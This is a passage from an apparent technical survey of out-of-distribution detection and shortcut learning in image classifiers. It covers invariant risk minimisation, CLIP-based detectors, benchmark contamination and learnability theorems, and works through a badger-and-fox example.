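The exact condition is hard to enforce, so in practice the method adds a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + γ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here Φ produces the logit directly, w is a single number that scales it, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero in an environment when scaling all the logits up or down would not reduce the loss there.

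In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed that, in a linear model, the objective is guaranteed to discard the environmental features only if there are more training environments than such features. Suppose there are two camera sites and two background features, each with a variance of 1. For badgers, the features average (2, 1) at one site and (1, 2) at the other, and for foxes the averages are the negatives of these. Each feature is more informative at one site than at the other, but their sum is equally informative at both, averaging 3 for badgers and −3 for foxes with a variance of 2. The objective therefore allows a model to use the sum, even though it consists entirely of background.

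Classifying animals by the sign of this sum gives an error rate of 1.7% at both training sites, but 92% at a third site where the averages for badgers are (−1, −1). Training on data from that site would have exposed the problem, but real photographs have far more than two background features.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a nonlinear network can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly and still behave like an ordinarily trained one in any environment that differs enough from the training environments, which is where people wanted to use the method.

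Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test of methods for generalising to new domains. They ran the methods on seven image collections, one made from Beery and colleagues' photographs, and gave every method the same network and opportunity for tuning. No method beat well-tuned ordinary training on the pooled data by more than one percentage point on average. Many earlier gains had apparently come from weak baselines, as in open-set recognition.

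Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Developers cannot tune on a domain from which they have no data, and the settings that score best on the training domains may lead the model to rely on the shortcut.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept a trained network's features and refitted only its final layer, using a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This took less computation than more elaborate methods and matched or beat them on the standard tests of spurious correlation. In the badger-and-fox example, refitting on photographs that pair each species equally often with each background would give the background a weight of zero. The result suggests that networks often learn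 the features people want, but that the final layer gives them too little weight.

Developers have to know which shortcut they want to prevent before they can collect such a dataset. They could balance the animals' backgrounds after reading Beery and colleagues' paper, but they would probably not think to check how a hospital archive stores colours. Other remedies need less specific knowledge. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) reports that annotating X-rays in more detail than one label per image reduced shortcut learning and improved diagnosis on external data. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes training the classifier on records of where radiologists look. Both methods can discourage a network from using a token in the corner of an X-ray even if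 nobody has noticed it, but they protect less against a cue inside the lungs, such as image sharpness.

### Shortcuts in newer models

Training on far larger and more varied data has not eliminated shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 kinds of misleading association behind errors that OpenAI's GPT-4o had made on questions about images. The best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1% of the resulting multiple-choice questions correctly. The test was built from one model's failures, so this figure does not show how often shortcuts cause errors in general. Developers have also released much stronger models since then. Training on examples of such associations raised accuracy to 78.4%, so it seems to help somewhat even with associations that the training did not include.

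Language models can use grammar as a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that they associate sentence patterns with subject areas. For example, a model that correctly answers "France" when asked which country Paris is in may give the same answer to a meaningless string of words that contains "Paris" and has the question's grammatical pattern.

Recognising animals at new camera sites also remains a research problem. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a way to recognise wildlife across regions and evaluates it on Beery and colleagues' photographs and on others from the African savanna.

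### Detectors with the same blind spots

When a badger appears against a background typical of foxes, only the combination is unfamiliar, because the badger is one of the classifier's classes and the background appears in the training data. Suppose the badger-and-fox classifier's weights have grown until the background contributes 5 to the logit and the shape contributes 0.2. A raccoon dog has neither animal's shape, so its shape contributes 0.

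| Photograph | Logit for "badger" | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badger, usual background | 5.2 | Badger | 99.5% |
| Badger, fox's background | −4.8 | Fox | 99.2% |
| Raccoon dog, badger's background | 5.0 | Badger | 99.3% |
| Raccoon dog, neither background | 0 | None favoured | 50% |

A detector that flags photographs with a top probability below 90% would flag only the last one. It would accept both the misclassified badger and the raccoon dog against the badger's background. If researchers tested it only on raccoon dogs in new surroundings, it would appear to work perfectly.

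*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021), by Ming and colleagues, studies this problem by separating invariant features, which define the class, from environmental ones, such as the background. Detection became much worse as environmental features correlated more strongly with labels in the training data. The paper also analyses theoretically why detection error is high when a classifier relies on environmental features, and it criticises common evaluations as too simple to capture such cases.

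Detectors that use the network's features instead of its final probabilities may do better. Experiments on retraining the last layer suggest that networks often still represent shape. If so, the misclassified badger has the features (−5, 1), a combination that neither class produces, and Mahalanobis distance could flag it, provided shape varies little within each class. But if the network does not represent shape, a raccoon dog and a badger in front of the same background have identical features, so no score computed from those features can separate them. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that networks can classify objects using almost none of the features people would use.

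A detector can also learn shortcuts. Outlier exposure carries the same risk as the design of the COVID-19 classifiers, because its ordinary images and its outliers come from different collections. The detector may learn to separate them by an incidental difference, such as image compression. If the test outliers share that difference, the detector will do well on the test but may still accept a raccoon dog photographed by the reserve's own cameras.

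## 2020–2026: Pretrained models and stricter test sets

Most of the detectors described so far start from a network trained only for its own task. From about 2020, researchers increasingly started from a network pretrained on a much larger and more varied dataset. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) suggest that pretraining makes a classifier less prone to shortcuts and therefore better at near-OOD detection. They offer this as an intuition, and their experiments measure detection but not shortcuts.

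### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Fort and colleagues mainly used Vision Transformers, image networks built from the same kind of layers as most language models. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection with about 21,000 categories. The researchers trained them further on CIFAR-100 and used Mahalanobis distance to detect CIFAR-10 images. The best network had an AUROC of 96%, versus 85% for the best earlier method they cite. The researchers also sorted a sample of the images by hand and estimated human performance at 96%.

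| Network pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| Larger ResNet | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision Transformer, further training stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Vision Transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |

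Pretraining alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the smaller ResNet did worse than the earlier method. The transformer design doesn't explain it either. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of detectors, tested transformers trained only on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They were about five points more accurate than a ResNet but had no clear advantage at detection.

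The last two rows of the table compare networks of similar accuracy, and the one pretrained with labels did about four points better. One likely reason is that ImageNet-21k contains the outlier classes. CIFAR-10's classes are common animals and vehicles, so the network had almost certainly learned to recognise frogs and lorries during pretraining, even though the test treats them as unknown. Vaze and colleagues avoided this kind of overlap in their bird experiments. The 96% result is good evidence about detecting unknown classes that appear in the pretraining data, but much weaker evidence about detecting those that do not.

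Fort and colleagues also gave the detector a few examples of the outliers. They trained a simple classifier on the known and outlier classes together and used the total probability it assigned to the known classes as the score. One image from each CIFAR-10 class raised AUROC to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%. The method is useful when users have already met the new classes, but these results only measure detection of outliers that were anticipated.

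### Text and DNA

Fort and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Hendrycks and colleagues that pretrained transformers improve detection in text as well. The same scores apply because a language model also turns its input into a list of features. Text from a different subject is easier to detect than a new category within the same subject, because its vocabulary usually differs.

Suppose a bank trains a classifier to sort customers' requests but gives it no category for closing a dead relative's account. Such a request is harder to detect as unfamiliar than a recipe, because it shares nearly all its words with the training requests, while a recipe shares few. Similarly, Hendrycks and Gimpel's tagger, which was trained on newspaper text, had detected tweets better than weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

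Fort and colleagues measured this effect more directly in DNA. They trained a BERT model to fill in missing letters in bacterial sequences, then trained it further to recognise the ten known classes in Ren and colleagues' benchmark. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC for detecting new classes rose from 64.8% to 77.5%. New classes were also easier to detect when they were genetically farther from every known class, a pattern much weaker in the older network.

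The improvement is smaller than it first appears. Fort and colleagues compare their result with the best earlier classifier-based score, 66%, but Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio had already reached 75.5%. The pretraining data also included unlabelled validation sequences, some from bacteria outside the ten known classes, though not from the test classes.

Real samples in this application can contain 60–80% unknown sequences, so false alarms would make up a much smaller share of all alarms than they would at the reserve.

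### Class names as reference points

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained so that an image and its own caption produce similar lists of numbers. A user can turn it into a classifier and detector without any training photographs:

1. The user writes a short text for each known class, such as "a photo of a badger".
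2. The text network converts each text into a list of numbers t_k, and the image network converts the photograph into a list z of the same length.
3. The system computes the similarity s_k = z · t_k for each class, after scaling every list to length 1.
4. It converts the similarities into probabilities, p_k = exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T), where T is a temperature.
5. The class with the highest probability is the answer, and that probability is also the detection score.

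Each class name therefore takes the place of the average of the training images used in Mahalanobis distance. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) uses this basic design in its method, maximum concept matching (MCM). MCM became a standard baseline, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

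Zhang and colleagues point out that MCM is equivalent to scoring by the top probability. MCM therefore shares that score's main weakness, which is overconfidence about images that match none of the class names well.

Given only the names of the known classes, Fort and colleagues' CLIP detector had an AUROC of 69.5% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, far below that of their fine-tuned transformer. It reached 93.1% on images of house numbers, which are far-OOD.

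### Adding the names of possible outliers

Fort and colleagues then added the CIFAR-10 class names to the list and used the total probability of the CIFAR-100 names as the score. This raised AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7%. For house numbers, adding the word "number" raised AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

The reverse test, with CIFAR-10 as the known data, also gave exactly 94.68%. Once users supply the outliers' names, detection becomes ordinary classification between two lists of names. The two totals add up to 1, so both tests rank the same images by the same quantity and must give the same result.

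The following invented similarities show what happens at the reserve with T = 0.01 if the staff think of raccoon dogs but not of drones.

| Photograph | Similarity to badger / fox / each deer | Similarity to "raccoon dog" | Top probability, four names | Total for the four names after adding "raccoon dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badger | 0.32 / 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.27 | 100% | 99% |
| Raccoon dog | 0.26 / 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.31 | 73% | 1% |
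| Drone | 0.18 / 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.14 | 61% | 99% |

Adding the name makes the raccoon dog very easy to detect but gives the drone the same score as a real badger. The drone's original score was low because its probability was spread over several names, and the new score adds those probabilities together.

Miyai and colleagues call the use of known outlier names infeasible in real applications, and describe several attempts to find names automatically:

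- ZOC generates candidate names from the image itself, but may fail to produce good ones when there are many known classes.
- NegLabel searches a large vocabulary and picks words according to their distance from the known class names.
- EOE asks a language model to suggest outliers, with different prompts for near-OOD and far-OOD tasks.

These methods don't require users to think of raccoon dogs, but they still need a suitable name from somewhere. NegLabel could leave out "raccoon dog" if it favours words far from "badger". EOE's users have to choose a prompt based on the kind of outlier they expect. CLIPN instead trains an additional text network on three million captioned images to represent "no", as in an image that does *not* show a badger. Simply writing "not a photo of a badger" works poorly, according to the developers of two related methods.

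Miyai and colleagues contrast open-ended detection with industrial inspection, where most anomalies are damaged versions of a known product and simple descriptions of damage work reasonably well. For open-ended detection, they rule out hand-written outlier names, even when the names improve benchmark scores. Descriptions aren't always enough in inspection either. One standard test counts an upside-down metal nut as a defect, but a detector can identify it only by comparing it with a photograph of a correctly placed nut.

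### Outside the list of classes

The usual definitions of OOD do not fit CLIP. Miyai and colleagues redefine an OOD image as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has named, regardless of whether CLIP was trained on similar images or can recognise what they show. CLIP's training data very likely included captioned photographs of raccoon dogs, so a raccoon dog at the reserve is OOD only because the user's list of classes doesn't include it.

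The new definition makes clear which images to flag, but it excludes some that a user might want to know about. An infrared photograph of a badger counts as in-distribution because "badger" is on the list of class names, even if CLIP's training data contains few infrared images and CLIP labels the animal "fox". The definition covers semantic shift but not covariate shift, which is left for the classifier to handle.

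Pretraining on web data also changes how to interpret a test. Researchers take many outlier images from public websites, so a web-trained model may have learned from the same photographs or from others of the same things. A high score shows that the model can separate the listed classes from other things, many of them probably familiar, but not how it would handle something absent from the web. To test that, researchers would have to search the model's training data, and OpenAI has not published CLIP's.

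The distinction between open-set recognition and OOD detection has also faded. Miyai and colleagues found no papers on open-set recognition with such models at leading conferences by June 2024, because researchers had moved its tests into "hard" OOD detection.

Miyai and colleagues describe unsolvable problem detection, a successor task for models that answer questions about images. A problem is unsolvable if the correct answer is missing from the options, the options have nothing to do with the question, or the question doesn't fit the image. A model passes a paired test only if it answers the solvable version correctly and declines to answer the unsolvable one, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

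In the experiments they summarise, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, two leading open models of the time, completely failed to withhold answers. OpenAI's GPT-4V did better but still scored below the upper bound. Adding "None of the above" to the options helped some models much more than others. Developers have since released far stronger models, so these results show only that the ability to recognise many things does not by itself make a model decline to answer.

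### Known objects in the outlier sets

As detectors improved, errors in the test sets mattered more. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of twelve outlier sets used to test classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They set aside unclear images and counted how many of the rest showed one of those classes.

| Supposed outliers | Images that show a known class |
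|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy classes | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard classes | 41.6% |
| The 360 dropped categories in the OpenMax test | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some errors come from overlapping categories. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". Others come from individual photographs, such as one of a table knife next to a plate or one of a striped texture that is actually a zebra.

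These errors penalise better models. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which the test counted as a mistake, while a weaker ResNet's low-confidence label of "squirrel monkey" counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, FPR fell by 25.6 points for the top probability and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance. The errors had therefore made the difference between the two methods look smaller than it was.

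Contamination also limits AUROC. Suppose a detector ranks every true outlier below every known image but cannot distinguish contaminated images from ordinary known ones. Its AUROC would be 58.4% + ½ × 41.6%, or about 79%, on the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and about 73% on the easy classes. Vaze and colleagues reported 72.8% on the hard classes and 78.7% on the easy ones. The easy-class result is higher than calculated, so their classifier must have given many contaminated images lower scores than ordinary known ones, perhaps because the known object was small or partly hidden. Still, some of the apparent detection errors were probably correct recognitions of known objects.

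Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They looked up the class definitions and inspected every image themselves, using a network's top five predictions to remind them which ImageNet classes to check for. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has a class "orangutan", but accepted the northern elephant seal because it isn't a sea lion. They argue that nobody can automate this filtering for difficult images, because a program that could do it would already solve the problem the test poses.

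Many of the eleven detection methods tested on NINCO had difficulty improving consistently on the top-probability baseline. ImageNet-OOD is a larger manually curated set, with 31,807 images in 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

Bitterwolf and colleagues' cleaning rule counts an image as OOD only if it contains no known class, so it would remove a photograph of a raccoon dog beside a badger. Dietterich and Guyer had predicted that detectors would miss such images. Removing them makes scores more reliable for images with one subject, but the cleaned test set can't be used to measure failures on mixed images.

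### Near and far in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5, published in October 2024, compares about 40 methods and uses separate outliers for training, tuning and testing. It leaves out the shrunken TinyImageNet and scene photographs from ODIN's tests because visible artefacts make them too easy to detect. It also corrects the first version, in which some classes of training outliers also appeared in the test set.

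The table shows AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from an image's features to those of similar training images. ASH removes most of the values in a late layer of the network and simplifies the rest.

| Near / far AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
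| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Energy score | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 | Not tested |

Rankings still depend on the data. ASH is the best of these methods on the full ImageNet test and the worst on CIFAR-10. Distance-based methods are useful only if the network's features separate the classes well. Mahalanobis distance performed best in Fort and colleagues' experiments with pretrained transformers, but it does little better than guessing on near-OOD ImageNet images.

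The best near-OOD score on the full ImageNet test was 82.2%, from a network that combined ASH with AugMix, a way of training on distorted copies of the images. The same network's far-OOD score was 96.1%. Part of this gap of about 14 points comes from how Zhang and colleagues defined the groups. For ImageNet, they called a set near-OOD if it was difficult for detectors. Kim and colleagues had instead used distance in ImageNet's category tree, which doesn't depend on how well detectors perform.

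Contaminated images may explain more of the gap, because Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD group consists of NINCO and most of the Semantic Shift Benchmark's hard classes. If the contamination rate is about the same as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' sample, the idealised detector described above would average only about 90%.

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure scores higher on near-OOD inputs than on far-OOD ones, the reverse of the usual order. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the outliers used in training, which resemble one of the near-OOD test sets. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the method's success in small experiments.

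In the same benchmark, the pretrained model CLIP, used with simple detectors, was much better at far-OOD detection than a network trained on ImageNet, but the near-OOD results were inconclusive. DINOv2, which was pretrained on unlabeled images, beat the ImageNet-trained network in every detection test with one newly trained layer on top.

### Shifted images of known classes

A detector might reach a high AUROC by reacting to anything unusual about an image. To test for this, OpenOOD v1.5 also uses full-spectrum scoring, which adds more images of known classes to the in-distribution group: images with blur or other corruption, drawings and other artistic versions, and new photographs collected the same way as ImageNet's. The detector should accept all of these while rejecting new classes.

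Most methods lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on the full ImageNet test. The method that uses the model's top probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of classes, fell the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best score was 69.7%, from AugMix combined with a detector that compares each image's features with a stored pattern for its class.

Accepting every image from a known class isn't always the best policy, because the classifier may mislabel it. The standard classifier labelled only 54% of the in-distribution images in this test correctly, compared with 76% when the altered images were left out. Under full-spectrum scoring, flagging an infrared badger is a false alarm even if the classifier would have called it a fox, whereas Kim and colleagues' benchmark would count the same flag as a success.

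Zhang and colleagues argue that a person would not see a blurred dog as unknown, and that flagging such images wastes a classifier's ability to generalise. This argument is strongest when the classifier labels the altered image correctly. At the reserve, a flag on a mislabelled badger would be useful because a person checks flagged photographs.

### Generated outliers

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generated test outliers instead of collecting them. They used a generative adversarial network, in which an image generator learns to fool a second network that tries to distinguish its output from real images. For near-OOD images, the generator minimises

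usual generator loss + λ_p × visual difference from the training images − λ_s × disagreement within an ensemble.

The visual difference compares features inside a separate trained network. The disagreement is the entropy measure described earlier for deep ensembles. The generator is therefore trained to make images that look like the training data but that several classifiers label differently. These images often contain pieces of familiar objects in a strange arrangement. Swapping the signs of the two added terms and using a different kind of generator produces images that look different but keep their original class.

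Detectors did worse on the generated near-OOD images than on standard outliers. One large Vision Transformer's AUROC fell from 91.4% on ImageNet-O to 84.7% on the generated images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 79.0% with CIFAR-10 as the outliers and 56.4% with generated ones. The models ranked in broadly the same order on both kinds of outliers, so Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that developers might not need a separate outlier set to compare detectors. They acknowledge that this assumes the standard tests reflect real use.

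The selection method also excludes an important kind of outlier, one that every network confidently assigns to the same class. For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues kept only images whose disagreement score was between 0.4 and 0.8. If every network confidently classified a raccoon dog as a badger, their disagreement would be close to zero, so the image would be left out.

Generated outliers can also serve as training data. Mukhoti and colleagues used them for outlier exposure with a CIFAR-100 classifier and raised its AUROC on TinyImageNet from 81.8% to 85.6%, compared with 83.0% when they used CIFAR-10 images as the outliers. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that its generated outliers worked better than real ones on CIFAR-100. The method doesn't need outlier photographs, but in this test the researchers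 gave it CIFAR-10's classes as outlier labels.

### The kinds of novelty the new sets contain

The stricter sets still mostly test kinds of novelty that their makers anticipated, though the examples are better chosen. The makers removed known objects, chose harder classes and separated tuning data from test data, but they had to decide which classes to include, as in the earlier open-set tests. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no way to randomly sample from the set of concepts" that might occur in use. A score on NINCO's 64 classes therefore can't be generalized to all future novelty the way an opinion poll's result can be generalized to a population.

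OpenOOD v1.5 also doesn't fully separate tuning data from test data. For ImageNet, it tunes detectors on 1,763 images from OpenImage-O and uses the rest of that collection as one of its far-OOD tests. Zhang and colleagues designed the two parts to share no classes, but the images come from the same source.

Bitterwolf and colleagues' "unit tests" come closer to testing detectors on inputs nobody anticipated. They are artificial images that don't resemble ordinary photographs, and some look like the output of a faulty camera. Many detectors did poorly on them, particularly those using methods that did well on natural images. Developers had therefore improved detection of new objects without making detectors reliable on inputs that look far stranger to a person.

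More recent work has returned to generalisation. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on 40,000 object-category pairs, chosen largely automatically to be out-of-distribution. The models' performance dropped notably even when the categories were common. Training on much of the web has therefore not made these models reliable on unusual examples of ordinary things. A detector that looks only for classes outside the user's list is not meant to flag such examples.

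## 2022–2026: Whether detection can work without knowing the outliers

A benchmark shows how a detector handles outliers that somebody has collected. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether an algorithm that sees only ordinary data can come with a guarantee about outliers that nobody has collected. They proved that no algorithm can in general, but found conditions under which some can.

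### Learnability without outliers

Learning theory calls a problem learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the best available classifier as its training set grows. In Fang and colleagues' version, the algorithm receives n labelled examples from the ID distribution and no outliers. It chooses a classifier from a set H, and each classifier in H answers either with one of the known labels or with "unknown". In use, a share π of the inputs comes from an outlier distribution. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

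average error of the chosen classifier − lowest error of any classifier in H ≤ ε(n)

for every combination of ID distribution, outlier distribution and π under consideration, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

This does not require perfect detection, only an error close to the lowest that H allows. But the best classifier can depend on π and on the outliers, and the training data contain no information about either. The algorithm therefore has to choose a classifier that is nearly the best both when outliers are absent and when there is little else. For one given pair of distributions, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable exactly when

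lowest error on the mixture = (1 − π) × lowest error on ID inputs + π × lowest error on outliers

for every π below 1. The equation holds only if avoiding false alarms and catching outliers involve no trade-off.

### When ordinary and novel inputs overlap

A badger and a raccoon dog photographed at dusk may look like the same dark smudge. Suppose 20% of ordinary photographs show a badger as this smudge, every novel photograph shows a raccoon dog as this smudge, and the classifier makes mistakes only on smudges.

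| Share of novel photographs | Error if the detector accepts smudges | Error if it flags them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |

The training photographs are the same in both rows, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which policy to choose. Flagging smudges at random doesn't help either, because whatever the probability of flagging, the error in one of the rows is at least 10 percentage points above the best possible.

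Fang and colleagues prove this in general. If ordinary and novel inputs can overlap, and H contains a classifier that is perfect on the ordinary inputs and another that flags every outlier, detection is not learnable. If the theory allows every possible pair of distributions, detection is also not learnable for any H whose classifiers don't all flag the same inputs.

The proof assumes that π, the proportion of novel inputs, is unknown. Staff who knew that 5% of the photographs were novel would accept the smudges and achieve the lowest possible error. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) defines learnability for a known π and notes that detection can then be learnable even when familiar and novel inputs overlap.

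AUROC doesn't depend on π, but overlap also prevents algorithms from maximising it. Suppose ordinary data consist of two pictures, A and B, each occurring half the time. All outliers look like A in one possible world and like B in another.

| Detector's ranking | AUROC if outliers look like A | AUROC if outliers look like B |
|---|---|---|
| B more ID-like than A | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A more ID-like than B | 0.25 | 0.75 |
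| Equal scores | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two AUROCs always add up to 1, so every algorithm scores 0.5 or less in at least one of the two worlds. Someone who knew the outliers could get 0.75 in either world, so the algorithm falls at least 0.25 short in that one. A larger training set doesn't help, because it only adds more copies of A and B. Fang and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for detectors built from neural networks.

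### When they are separate

No detector can separate identical pictures, so a fairer problem assumes that ordinary and novel inputs have disjoint supports, meaning that no input can be both. Detection can still fail, for example if the classifiers in H, the set the learner can choose from, are too simple.

In a simple example, a detector accepts photographs whose brightness lies within a chosen interval. Ordinary photographs have a brightness of 1 or 3, equally often, and novel ones have a brightness of 2. An interval from 1 to 3 accepts everything, so its error is π, the share of photographs that are novel. An interval around 1 alone flags all the novel photographs but also half of the ordinary ones, so its error is (1 − π)/2. The wider interval is better when π is below a third, and the narrower one is better when π is above a third.

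Fang and colleagues show that the same difficulty arises for every hypothesis class H of finite VC dimension, provided that for each input, some classifier in H flags it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier in H can accept. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees success.

A richer hypothesis space H doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one of N possible inputs is the outlier and the rest are ordinary and equally common. If the training set is tiny compared with N, the outlier and almost every ordinary input met in use are new to the algorithm. An algorithm that accepts a fraction q of unfamiliar inputs misses the outlier with probability q, averaged over the outlier's possible identities, and wrongly flags nearly 1 − q of the ordinary inputs. When half of all inputs in use are outliers, its average error is close to 50% for any q. Even after training on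 N random draws, about 37% of the ordinary inputs remain unseen, and no algorithm can bring the average error below about 18%.

Photographs resemble this case if an algorithm compares them pixel by pixel, because almost every new picture of a badger differs from all the training pictures. To do better, the algorithm needs some basis for treating a new picture as equivalent to an old one.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, with no restriction on H, the failure remains even if the algorithm can take any number of examples before stopping. For any learning rule, some pair of non-overlapping distributions makes the expected error at least π(1 − π), where π is the share of outliers. With 10% outliers, this minimum is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that accepts everything. Their proof uses a set of classifiers that each flag a single point. This set has a VC dimension of 1, so the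 result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever H contains a perfect detector.

### Conditions that restore learnability

One of Fang and colleagues' positive results concerns fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the outputs of all units in the previous layer. They prove that, for separate distributions, detection is learnable at some network size if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, suitably larger networks work too. The theorem covers error and AUROC, and it applies to networks with an "unknown" output and to detectors that use either the top probability, with or without a temperature, or the energy score.

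Digital photographs meet the condition: a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so about 10^7,398 images are possible. But the theorem describes what happens as the training set grows without limit. The example with N inputs shows that a guarantee for every separate pair can require about as many training examples as there are inputs.

Fang and colleagues present the result as theoretical support for the top probability, ODIN and the energy score. That support is weak, because they prove only that some algorithm can find a network for which these scores work, and ordinary classifier training may not find one.

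Other conditions restrict the distributions. If there are only finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. This condition requires that, for each ID distribution, a single classifier be nearly the best on both the ordinary data and every outlier distribution that might accompany that data. The excess error can then shrink almost as fast as 1/√n. Because the condition depends on the outliers, nobody can verify it from ordinary data alone.

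A related result assumes that an even mixture of ordinary and novel inputs has a density between 1/b and b throughout the input space, for some constant b. The outliers therefore can't be concentrated at a few isolated points, as they are in the example with N inputs. The result also assumes that H contains a perfect classifier and is not too complex.

Far-OOD detection, where every outlier is farther than some distance τ from the support of the ordinary data, is the most familiar case in which detection can work. If the inputs are also bounded, a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible error as its training set grows. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with ordinary ones, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible there. They advise against expecting any detector to work in every case.

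### Sample sizes that depend on the distribution

Fang and colleagues' definition requires one training-set size large enough for every distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability. They also study non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm keeps drawing ordinary examples until it has enough. It must eventually stop, but the number it draws may depend on the distribution.

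Their main procedure considers every pair of distributions that could have produced the training sample and accepts an input only if none of those pairs could produce it as an outlier. It therefore never accepts a true outlier, and the remaining question is how many ordinary inputs it flags.

When outliers are always farther than τ from the ordinary data, none can lie within τ of a training example, so the detector simply accepts everything within that distance and flags the rest. The algorithm can estimate its false-alarm rate on fresh ordinary examples and stop once that rate is low.

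No fixed sample size works for all distributions of this kind. If ordinary inputs are spread evenly along a line of length L, each training example covers at most 2τ of the line, so covering all of it takes at least L/(2τ) examples. Since L can be any length, this number has no upper limit. A single sample size is enough if there is a known limit on how far the ordinary data spread.

That sample size may be enormous. If ordinary inputs with 20 features filled a cube with sides of only 4τ, covering the cube would take at least 43 trillion balls of radius τ. The theorem guarantees success with enough data, but for inputs as complex as photographs, that much data may be unobtainable unless the photographs occupy a much smaller region.

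The table lists Garov and Chaudhuri's results. In every row, the ordinary and novel inputs have disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | Sample size may depend on the distribution | One sample size for all distributions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Outliers lie farther than a known τ from the ordinary data | Learnable | Learnable if the spread of the ordinary data has a known limit |
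| The density of the ordinary data, or of the outliers, changes gradually | Learnable | Learnable if the spread of the ordinary data has a known limit |
| The support of the ordinary data is convex | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| The support is convex and the ordinary data have a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions, even with limited spread |

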